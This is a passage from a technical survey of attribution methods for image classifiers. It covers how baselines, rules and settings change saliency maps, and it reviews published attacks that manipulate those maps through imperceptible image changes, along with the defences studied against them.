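Martin and Haufe keep combinations of features but add causal knowledge. In their main example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. A breakfast with 100 grams of carbohydrate raises the reading by 40 units, as much as diabetes does. Under ordinary Shapley values, eating carbohydrate appears to make diabetes less likely, because a large breakfast can account for a high reading. Their modified version gives carbohydrate no importance, but it requires a diagram of what causes what, which nobody has for the pixels of a photograph.

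Other extensions need only data. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend patterns to models that add up a nonlinear function of each feature. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced, works with any classifier in three steps:

1. Approximate the classifier near the image with a linear model, using a method such as LIME.
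2. Apply this linear model to the training images and give more weight to those close to the image.
3. Regress each feature on the linear model's output. The slopes are the attributions.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate it with three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where s1, s2 and d are independent. The class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign, so x3 is a suppressor. A classifier can compute (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1 · s2. Its derivative with respect to x3 is s1 − s2, which is rarely zero. PatternLocal gives x3 an attribution of zero because the contributions of d cancel in the regression.

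PatternLocal mostly outperformed the other methods Gjølbye and colleagues tested on synthetic images with suppressors. They note that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had shown weaknesses on such images. But PatternLocal needs training images in which the same position means roughly the same thing, as in brain scans taken from a standard angle. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold for natural photographs, the kind of image Kindermans and colleagues built PatternAttribution for.

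### Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients

PatternAttribution corrects for distractors but not for saturation. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, demonstrate this with a network that computes

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x1 − x2)).

The score rises with x1 − x2 until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At the input (3, 1), the score is 1 but the ReLU is off, so PatternAttribution gives (0, 0). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5). It handles saturation but assigns some of the score to the pixel that contains only noise.

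Their combined method uses the pattern-modified gradient in Integrated Gradients instead of the ordinary one. At (3, 1) it gives (1.5, 0), so the first pixel gets credit despite saturation and the second gets none.

In this example, the combination's map sums to 1.5 while the score has risen by only 1, so completeness no longer holds. In the linear example with y = 0.5, the combination gives (2.5, 0) when ε = 2 and (−1.5, 0) when ε = −2. The pattern removes the second pixel from the map, but multiplying by the first pixel's value brings back the glare recorded there, so the attribution changes sign while the score stays the same. PatternAttribution gives (0.5, 0) in both cases.

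Schwarzenberg and Castle compared the combined method with nine others by replacing the 100 highest-ranked patches in each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The combined method lowered VGG-16's confidence fastest. PatternAttribution performed about as well as guided backpropagation and several methods that average gradients over noisy images or varied baselines, and better than Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. Its large lead in the original experiment therefore came partly from being compared with weaker methods. Schwarzenberg and Castle caution that their ranking is definitive only against methods without adjustable settings, because the other methods might have done better with different settings.

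### Beyond VGG-16

Most of the evidence on PatternAttribution comes from one architecture, VGG-16. Kindermans and colleagues tested the method on that network and restricted their analysis to linear and convolutional layers with ReLUs, max pooling or softmax. Schwarzenberg and Castle used ready-made patterns for the same network. Sixt and colleagues found that the method loses information from the network's later layers, but they based their explanation on a single set of patterns.

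Alber also demonstrates the method on VGG-16. He notes that newer networks contain batch normalisation and layers that merge several branches, and that these layers may need their own backward rules. Each network also needs its own patterns, so a user who downloads a trained classifier but has no suitable images can't compute a map.

PatternAttribution is harder to apply to vision transformers because attention has no fixed filter for which to estimate a pattern. Smooth activation functions also lack a clear point at which the two-component estimator can separate its two cases.

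## How much does the map depend on settings the user chooses?

Guided backpropagation almost always gives the same map for the same network and image. The other three methods each leave the user a choice that affects the map. The table shows how much one such choice can change the map of the small network at (2, 1), where the score is 2.5.

| Method | What the user chooses | One choice | Another choice |
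|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline, path, number of steps | Baseline (0, 0): (1, 1.5) | Baseline (1, 1): (0.5, 0) |
| LRP | Rule and constants for each layer | LRP-0: (0, 2) | z+ rule: (1.67, 0.83) |
| PatternAttribution | Images for estimating the patterns, estimator | x1 and x2 vary equally: (1.25, 1.25) | x1 has three times the variance of x2: (1.88, 0.63) |
| Guided backpropagation | Which ReLUs follow the modified rule | All: (1, 1) | – |

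For Integrated Gradients and LRP, the user's choice reverses the ranking of the two pixels. The PatternAttribution maps assume independent pixels and the linear estimator, and differ only because their patterns come from different training images. The patch test by Kindermans and colleagues on VGG-16 showed that the choice of estimator also matters.

Having few settings makes a method easier to reproduce but not more correct. Guided backpropagation, for example, has its settings built in, and its map of the small network leaves out h2 every time.

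### Choosing a baseline

When the baseline of Integrated Gradients moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution of x2 drops to zero because x2 has the same value in the image and the baseline. Only x1 changes, from 1 to 2, so it receives the entire rise in the score from 2 to 2.5. Both maps are correct, but the first explains why the score is 2.5 rather than 0, and the second why it is 2.5 rather than 2. The baseline can also change an attribution's sign. With the baseline (0, 2), the map is (1.67, −1.17). The attribution of x2 is negative because x2 falls from 2 to 1 between the baseline and the image, which lowers the score.

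A black baseline hides black objects in photographs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the map although the network recognises the animal. A baseline of any other single colour hides objects of that colour. In the paper's medical example, the baseline for blood sugar is 0, so a patient with a blood sugar of 0 gets zero attribution for it, even though that level would be fatal.

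They compare several alternatives:

- **Maximum distance.** Each pixel of the baseline takes the permitted value farthest from the image's own. No pixel matches its baseline, but the baseline still contains a lot of information about the image.
- **Blur.** A blurred copy of the image removes detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, so the map favours edges and texture.
- **Noise.** The baseline consists of random values, or of the image plus random noise. Some pixels will match their baseline by chance.
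- **Training images.** The user computes many maps, each with a different training photograph as the baseline, and averages them. This method is called expected gradients.

Averaging the maps from several baselines reduces the effect of any one baseline. In the small network, the average of the maps for (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (0.75, 0.75). Its values sum to 1.5, which is the image's score minus the average score of the two baselines. But the user still has to decide which baselines to average.

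Sturmfels and colleagues tested alternative baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour or a blurred version and recorded how fast the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, and the blur baseline did equally well when the test also used blur. When they removed a box around the map's centre of mass, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Objects in these photographs tend to be in the middle, which is also where a random map has its centre of mass.

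The comparison does not identify a best baseline, and the result for blur suggests why such a test can't easily find one. The replacement for a removed pixel is itself a baseline, so the test can favour maps that treat missing pixels the same way. The comparison also used 500 samples for every baseline, although averaging over many baselines takes more samples to converge than using a single one.

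### Choosing the number of steps

The number of steps is less of a problem, because adding steps brings the sum closer to a definite integral. In the small network with a zero baseline, ten steps are enough to produce the exact map.

Sturmfels and colleagues found that the class score on their photographs rose steeply near the baseline and then flattened. Integrated Gradients can miss much of that rise if it uses too few steps. They used 500 steps and suggest comparing the completeness gap (the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in score from baseline to image) with the size of the score. A small gap shows only that the total is about right, since errors at individual pixels can cancel out.

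### Do newer paths remove the choice?

Along the straight line from the baseline to the image, all pixels change at the same rate. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, use a path that depends on the network and changes the least important pixels first. On a photograph of a flower pot, their map had less noise outside the pot than the straight-line map. Another variant, Blur Integrated Gradients, follows progressively blurred copies of the image.

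Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the missing information by the network's output instead of by an image. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the class probabilities for the image.
2. Plan a series of target probabilities that leads from these to equal probabilities.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the network's probabilities move towards the next target, and repeat this for each target.
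4. At each alteration, multiply the gradient of the class score by the change in each pixel. The sum of these products, with its sign reversed, is the map.

The targets follow the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability turns a distribution into a point on a sphere, where the shortest path is an arc of a great circle. If a network is certain of one of two classes, the target halfway to (0.5, 0.5) is therefore about (0.85, 0.15), whereas a straight line would give (0.75, 0.25).

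Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. The table shows the results for two of the networks. The insertion test restores pixels to a blurred image, starting with the highest-ranked, so a larger area under the network's confidence curve is better. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, so a smaller area is better. The magnitude score also reflects whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence.

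| Measure | Network | Integrated Gradients | FRInGe | Blur Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.492 | 0.563 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.647 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.096 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.271 | 0.240 | 0.174 |
| Magnitude, insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.597 | 0.577 |
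| | Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.761 | 0.735 |

Blur Integrated Gradients and FRInGe, the two newer methods, both beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on all three measures. Blur Integrated Gradients scores best on insertion and deletion, but Martino and Tschiatschek point out that these tests blur the image just as the method's own path does. FRInGe had the highest magnitude score of the eleven methods on five of the six networks.

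FRInGe users don't have to pick a baseline image, but they must still limit how much the prediction and the pixels may change at each step, and decide how strongly to smooth the altered images. Martino and Tschiatschek chose these values separately for each network. Their tuning score, which combined insertion, deletion and a third measure of faithfulness, was most sensitive to the limit on pixel changes and the amount of smoothing. The procedure may also stop before the probabilities are equal, and completeness then holds relative to the image it has reached. Under small changes to the input image, maps from ordinary Integrated Gradients changed less than FRInGe's on four of the six networks.

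### Searching for the best LRP rules

LRP has by far the most possible settings. Choosing one of four rules for each of VGG-16's 16 layers with weights gives about 4.3 billion combinations, before setting ε or γ. Researchers therefore assign rules to groups of layers. For example, Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe using the ε rule near the output and the αβ rule below it.

The best LRP rule can change with the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

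Pahde and colleagues searched more systematically. They divided VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16, into four groups of layers and tried six values of γ, from 0 to 10, in each group. They ran every combination with and without canonisation, which merges batch normalisation into neighbouring layers, for a total of 2,592 configurations.

In layer-wise relevance propagation, the effect of γ depended on which layers it was applied to. Its value in the convolutional layers nearest the image largely determined how stable the map was under small changes to the image, while its value in the other layers had no effect on stability. Its value in the fully connected layers had the most influence on whether maps for different classes differed. High values near the image reduced noise and improved faithfulness, overlap with the object, and concentration on few pixels. But these last three measures each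 had a different best configuration, and the resulting maps looked different.

Canonisation can also make the map more or less faithful. Pahde and colleagues measured faithfulness by the average drop in the network's output as they blurred the highest-ranked regions. On DenseNet-121, canonisation increased this drop from 0.15 to 0.31 for the z+ rule. On EfficientNet-B0, it reduced the drop from 0.29 to 0.20 for a combination based on α = 2 and β = 1.

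A finer search suggests that, for a given network, many settings can be nearly as good as the best one. *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022) tested two combinations of rules on VGG-16 with 50 photographs of axolotls. Each combination had two adjustable constants with 16 values each, which gave 256 settings. The score was the area under the curve of the network's output as an algorithm painted over patches of the image, starting with the most relevant.

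The combination with the γ rule in the lower layers and the ε rule above did best at γ ≈ 0.27 and ε ≈ 1, with an area of 243. Values of γ from 0.1 to 1 and of ε from 0.4 to 1 were close to the optimum. The other combination used the γ rule in nearly every layer, with γ decreasing towards the output, and its best area was 251, 3% worse. When Bermúdez Schettino removed the least relevant patches first, the best γ in the first combination fell to about 0.14. The best maps from all these searches looked much the same and resembled the map from a published tutorial that sets both constants to 0.25. However, all the photographs in the main search showed one kind of animal, so other values might work better for other classes.

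Even the same value of ε can have different effects in different programs. Bermúdez Schettino describes one program that adds ε to the denominator with the matching sign, and another that first multiplies ε by the root mean square of the layer's inputs. If a relevance of 1 arrives at h2 and ε is 0.25, pixel x1 receives 2.67 from the first program and 1.93 from the second. A program that always adds ε, whatever the sign of the denominator, divides by zero when the total input is −0.25. In the thesis's experiments, a version without safeguards produced maps with isolated patches whose relevance was several orders of magnitude too large.

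LRP rules can be checked against a known answer on artificial data. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares them on artificial networks of connected nodes in which the researchers had planted the nodes that determine the answer. On most of these datasets, where the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, the ε and γ rules always ranked a planted node first and gave the planted nodes about 93–98% of the relevance, while the αβ and z+ rules did worse. When very few nodes carried the signal, accuracy fell to about 80% and every rule gave those nodes less than a quarter of the relevance.

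That ranking is a reason not to use the z+ rule by default, but it may not hold for photographs, where the ε rule with a tiny constant gives speckled maps.

### Choices that every method shares

With any method, the user must choose whether to explain the class score or the probability. Suppose the small network has a second class with the score −f, so the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)). With a zero baseline, the Integrated Gradients map is (1, 1.5) for the score but about (0.30, 0.19) for the probability, which reverses the ranking of the two pixels. Most of the rise in probability happens on the first half of the line, where x1 contributes twice as much as x2. On the second half, only x2 raises the score, but the probability is already above 95% and can rise by less than 5 percentage points.

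A colour image also has three attributions per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the user needs to combine them. Suppose they are 3, −2 and −1:

- Adding them gives 0, so the pixel looks irrelevant.
- The largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues used for gradients, is 3.
- Squaring the positive values and adding them gives 9.

Adding the channels is the only one of these options that preserves the map's total. Pahde and colleagues added the channels for photographs but used the squares for a set of computer-generated scenes, following an earlier benchmark.

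The user also has to decide how to display negative values. Sturmfels and colleagues add the channels and take the absolute value, which makes evidence for and against the class look the same. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't make the rest of the map look black. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the brightest colour, however much their attributions differ. These decisions also affect the results of tests that compare maps before and after randomising a network's weights.

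A reader can't tell from an attribution map which settings produced it. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use these maps, so that authors report choices such as the baseline, the path and the propagation rule.

### How much do single maps change?

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much a map changes when one setting changes and the others stay fixed. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, trained on adversarially altered images. All four networks classified every photograph correctly, though the robust versions are less accurate on ImageNet overall, at 51% and 56% compared with 69% and 76% for the ordinary versions.

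Most of the settings belonged to methods other than the four compared here. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The sliding-patch method covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in probability. LIME greys out random groups of image segments and estimates each segment's effect. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blurred area that removes the evidence for the class. The table shows the average SSIM between a reference map and maps made with the altered setting.

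| Setting varied | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Sliding patch: width changed by 1 pixel | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sliding patch: widths from 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

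The low values for LIME are striking because changing the random seed is no reason for the explanation to change. Patch width is a meaningful setting, but the right value depends on the size of the object. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background, patches up to 29 pixels wide gave blank maps because covering so little of the ball hardly changed the prediction.

Small differences between maps can still matter in practice. Changing the patch width by one pixel left the maps of the ordinary networks very similar. But when Bansal and colleagues used the maps to locate the main object in each photograph, the error for a single image typically varied by 0.09 on GoogLeNet and 0.12 on ResNet-50, about a quarter of the average error.

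Averages over a whole dataset hide changes in individual maps. If a new setting raises the error on one image from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers it on another from 0.6 to 0.2, the average stays at 0.4, although both maps have changed. Changing LIME's random seed altered individual maps considerably, but changing the number of segments moved the dataset's average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed did. A benchmark that reports only averages can therefore make a method look reliable even when its map for an individual image depends on the seed.

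Maps of the robust networks were usually more stable. Across the settings and three measures of accuracy, their scores varied 2.4 times less on average than those of the ordinary networks. The robust networks' plain gradients also changed much less when the researchers added noise to the image. The main exception was the wide range of patch sizes, where the robust ResNet-50's maps were less alike than the ordinary one's. Bansal and colleagues note that the robust networks learned to withstand changes to individual pixels, not the removal of whole patches or segments. A map's instability can therefore come partly from the network, so a comparison of methods on one network may not hold for another.

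Smoothing can also hide the difference between the networks. The plain gradient maps of the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50 had an average similarity of 0.24. Using guided backpropagation for the ordinary network, while keeping the plain gradient for the robust one, raised the similarity to 0.38. Increasing the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad also raised it. Smoothed maps may therefore give the false impression that an ordinary network is robust.

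For Integrated Gradients, Bansal and colleagues varied only the number of runs they averaged, with 100 steps in each. They did not compare baselines, paths, LRP rules or PatternAttribution's patterns. The searches over baselines and LRP rules used other networks, images and scores, so no study ranks all four methods by how much their maps depend on the user's settings.

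## Can a small change to the image replace the map?

Someone can replace an attribution map by altering the image, without touching the method's settings. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see, and the prediction can stay the same. Such manipulations grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network predict the wrong class. A manipulated map could mislead a doctor who chooses a biopsy site from the part of a scan that the map highlights.

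### Scrambling the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou attacked the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. A program altered each photograph in 300 small steps, each chosen to change the map as much as possible. It then kept the version whose map had changed most among those that SqueezeNet still gave the original label. No colour value could change by more than a fixed limit, such as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

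Some of the attacks lowered the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, and others moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third kind pulled the map towards a region the attacker chose. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the maps from all three methods shifted to a cloud above the truck, while the network still predicted "trailer truck".

Ghorbani and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Random changes of plus or minus 8 reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods but left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. The low overlap exaggerates the change in the maps because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image, and neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without altering the map's general look. The deliberate changes reduced the overlap much further and also moved the highlighted area.

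Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. It was also the most robust on CIFAR-10, where all the maps were less fragile than on ImageNet.

### Copying a chosen map

An attacker can also choose what the new map will look like. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made the map of one photograph look like the map of another. They tested Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, along with the gradient and gradient × input.

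Their program searches for an altered image x* that makes the following sum small:

‖h(x*) − target‖² + γ · ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the attribution map, g is the network's output for all classes, and x is the original image. The first term measures how far the new map is from the target, and the second measures how much the output has changed. The constant γ sets the balance between them. Neither term penalises a visible change to the image, so Dombrowski and colleagues measured that separately.

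The search needs to calculate how the map changes with each pixel, which for a gradient map means differentiating the gradient. In a ReLU network, this second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate how to change the pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a softplus during the search, then checked the finished image on the original ReLU network.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the attack on each method using a trained VGG-16 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They took the target map from a second random photograph. For Integrated Gradients, they used a baseline of zero and 30 steps. For LRP, they used the zB rule at the input layer and the z+ rule elsewhere. They estimated the patterns for PatternAttribution from part of the ImageNet training set.

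The new maps closely resembled their targets for every method. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat, and in another, the map showed the text "this explanation was manipulated". The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. VGG-16's prediction stayed the same for all of them, and the median change in its output vector was about 0.001. The gradient attack worked about equally well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and the LRP attack also succeeded on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

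Dombrowski and colleagues added up the absolute values of the three colour channels before comparing maps. This made the attack a little easier, because it had to reproduce how strongly each pixel counted but not whether the pixel counted for or against the class.

### Is any method harder to manipulate?

Dombrowski and colleagues tuned the search separately for each method, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. They ran 500 iterations for Integrated Gradients and 1,500 for the other methods, and used a step size for Integrated Gradients 25 times the one for LRP. A slightly better imitation for one method may only reflect a better-tuned search.

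Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, repeated the attack on 100 photographs with VGG-16, mostly with the same settings. They left out PatternAttribution and added the average of the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP maps. The first two columns of numbers show how much more the map resembled the target after the attack than before, so 0 would mean the attack had failed. The last column comes from a different attack, which tried to erase all attribution from a square in the middle of the map.

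| Method | Gain in PCC | Gain in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image | Attribution left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 | 1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 | 4% |
| Average of three maps | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 | 14% |

In the PCC column, Integrated Gradients looks like the easiest method to manipulate, although Ghorbani and colleagues found it the hardest. The size of the changes to the image may explain part of the disagreement. Ghorbani and colleagues gave every method the same limit on how far a colour value could move. Rieger and Hansen set no such limit, and their attack on Integrated Gradients changed the image almost four times as much as their attack on the gradient did. Integrated Gradients may therefore be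 hard to manipulate with a small change to the image but easy with a larger one. This is a guess, because the two experiments also used different networks and had different goals.

None of the single methods came close to resisting. For PatternAttribution, the 100 photographs of Dombrowski and colleagues are still the main evidence.

### Why a small change can have such a large effect

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attacks geometrically. Images that receive the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, much as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends, moving along it turns the gradient while the score stays the same.

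The small network has such a bend where h2 switches off. The contour line for a score of 2.5 consists of two straight pieces that meet at (1.5, 1). The points (1.51, 1) and (1.49, 1.01) both lie on this line, but the gradient turns by 45 degrees between them, from (0, 2) to (1, 1). An attacker who knows where this corner is can therefore turn the gradient map by 45 degrees without changing the score.

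For networks with softplus activations, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. The softplus with sharpness β is ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which comes closer to a ReLU as β grows. Let n be the gradient rescaled to length 1, and let p and q be two nearby images with the same score. Then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q).

In this formula, λ is the greatest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, d is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. A circle illustrates the first inequality in two dimensions. If its radius is 0.1, its curvature is 10, so moving 0.05 along it turns the perpendicular by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. On a flat surface, the perpendicular doesn't turn.

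The formula suggests two reasons why the attacks succeed. The surface may curve sharply, and if it is folded, the route along it between two almost identical images may be long.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU networks, though. As β grows and the activation function approaches the ReLU, the bound grows without limit and no longer restricts how much the gradient can change. Because it is only an upper bound, it guarantees a stable gradient when curvature is low, but doesn't guarantee that an attacker will find a harmful change when curvature is high.

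Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) remove some of these restrictions in a follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They allow the output to change slightly and bound the change in the ordinary gradient by the length of the path between the images times the largest size of the matrix of second derivatives. They also derive a version of this bound for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights, which implies that keeping the weights small during training makes the gradients harder to manipulate.

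Only experiments support the geometric explanation for LRP, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. The small network illustrates why these methods need their own argument, since its guided backpropagation map can also jump, but not always where the gradient does. For f, guided backpropagation ignores h2, so the map is (1, 1) at both points and the corner has no effect. For the second class, whose score is h2 − h1, the map changes from (1, −1) to (0, 0) between the same two points.

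Ghorbani and colleagues add that images have a great many pixels. Suppose the score is s(w · x), where s is a smooth curve, and every pixel moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each derivative then changes, relative to its size, by approximately

ε · (|w1| + |w2| + …) · s''(w · x) / s'(w · x).

If the weight vector has a fixed length, the sum in brackets can grow with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which fits the finding that CIFAR-10 maps were less fragile. But the model is too simple to explain the attacks by itself, because every derivative changes by the same factor. The ranking of the pixels therefore stays the same, and so does a map that software rescales before drawing it. An attacker can rearrange a map only if the network has at least two units with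 different weights, like h1 and h2.

### Is the manipulated map wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues think the fragility comes from the network, and they don't conclude that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient correctly describes how sensitive the network is at a single image, both before and after the attack. That sensitivity differs between the two images, even though they look the same.

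The same defence applies to Integrated Gradients. Its map of a manipulated image still satisfies completeness, and because the score has hardly changed, the map's total is nearly the same as before. A user who checks the sum to see whether the integration used enough steps won't notice the attack.

This argument is harder to make for guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution or LRP with the z+ rule, because these methods replace the ordinary rules of differentiation and nothing guarantees that either map is correct.

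But even a correct map can be useless to its reader. If a small change to a photograph of a dog can give it the gradient map of a cat, then the map for one photograph doesn't show where the evidence for "dog" is in a nearly identical one. Most readers want to know about the picture they see rather than about one exact list of pixel values.

### Do attacks carry over to other methods?

If each attack fooled only one method, a user could check a map by computing another with a different method. Rieger and Hansen altered 100 photographs to manipulate guided backpropagation, then computed LRP maps of the same photographs. The LRP maps moved much less towards the target map than the guided backpropagation maps did. An attacker who doesn't know which method the user will choose is therefore at a disadvantage, at least with these two.

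Using the gradient and Integrated Gradients together gives less protection, because an attack on the gradient can also affect Integrated Gradients. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) altered 200 ImageNet photographs to target only the gradient maps of ResNet-50. The alterations also changed the Integrated Gradients maps, and changed them more than the SmoothGrad maps. An attacker can therefore manipulate Integrated Gradients by attacking the gradient, which takes far less computation than attacking Integrated Gradients directly.

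Wang and colleagues say the likely cause is a ridge in the score. The function max(x1, x2), for example, has a ridge where its inputs are equal. At (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) the score is 1.01, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The straight lines from a zero baseline to these points stay on opposite sides of the ridge, so Integrated Gradients changes from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). Averaging gradients along a line helps when the line crosses a bend, as in the small network, but not when it runs beside one.

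Wang and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their tests because it may not be sensitive to the model, and LRP because it works on fewer kinds of network.

### Smoothing and averaging as defences

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which should help if sharp bends cause the problem. It computes the map on a copy of the network that replaces ReLUs with softplus activations, which round off the bends, and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. As they lowered β, the maps of manipulated photographs came to resemble the original maps again for all the methods they tested. A value of β around 1 worked well.

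In the small network, β-smoothing with β = 1 gives gradients of about (0.42, 1.43) at (1.51, 1) and (0.43, 1.42) at (1.49, 1.01), so the jump disappears. But the smoothed map doesn't match the network's true gradient at either point. Rieger and Hansen therefore object that the method uses one network to classify and another to explain, which they think defeats the purpose of an explanation.

SmoothGrad has a similar effect to β-smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over infinitely many noisy inputs gives exactly the softplus gradient if the noise follows a particular distribution that looks much like a bell curve. For deeper networks, they found only that the two methods' maps look alike. β-smoothing takes less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of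 the image, typically 10 to 50.

Wang and colleagues bound how much a SmoothGrad map can change between two images, for networks of any depth. SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a blurred version of the score, and blurring limits how quickly the gradient can change. If the score never exceeds F in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation σ, the maps for two images differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the images. Doubling σ cuts this limit to a quarter. As with other smoothing methods, the map describes a blurred version of the network rather than the network itself.

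Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps directly, to test whether smoothing works against an attacker who knows about it. Across 100 attempts each on the gradient and LRP, maps smoothed with β-smoothing or SmoothGrad were substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones. β-smoothing also helped the other four methods. The attacks on β-smoothed maps mostly ran for fewer iterations, so longer attacks might do better. Wang and colleagues attacked SmoothGrad directly on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same limits on colour changes for every method. By most measures, its maps changed less than those of the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Still, Dombrowski and colleagues caution in their 2020 paper that averaging over noisy inputs isn't completely safe.

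Rieger and Hansen average different methods instead of noisy copies. They rescale the maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP so that each sums to 1, then take the mean. Their attacker knew the network, the three methods and their weights in the mixture. The gain in PCC was 0.54 for the averaged map and at least 0.74 for the single methods.

They also found that the attack on the average changed the image least, and they took this as further support for the defence. It could equally mean that the attack was weaker. The change was about half as large as for the gradient and an eighth as large as for guided backpropagation, so the test doesn't show how the average would hold up against an equally large change. It may hold up poorly, since the attack on the central square removed 86% of the attribution there even from the average.

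Averaging also makes the map harder to interpret, because the three methods address different questions and their mean answers none of them exactly.

### Attackers with less access

All of these attacks assume the attacker has a copy of the network and can compute derivatives through it. That is realistic for a published network but not for one behind a company's website. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the predictions and maps that such a service returns. It blends pixels from an image of the runner-up class into the original, choosing the pixels that the attribution method ranks highest. It takes a single step instead of hundreds.

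They tested it on ImageNet with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines. For all three, the faded-in pixels changed the maps considerably more than random noise did, and the effect was larger on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-18. The attack is cruder than the one by Dombrowski and colleagues because it alters the map without steering it towards a chosen target. At the strongest blends, the change to the image is quite visible. Some of the change in the map may also be legitimate, because if the altered photograph of a dog contains faint traces of a cat, a faithful map may well reflect them.

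*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends such attacks to models that process images and text together. It assumes an attacker with partial knowledge of the model, and reports that the attack works on several architectures and explanation methods.

### Guarantees for individual pixels

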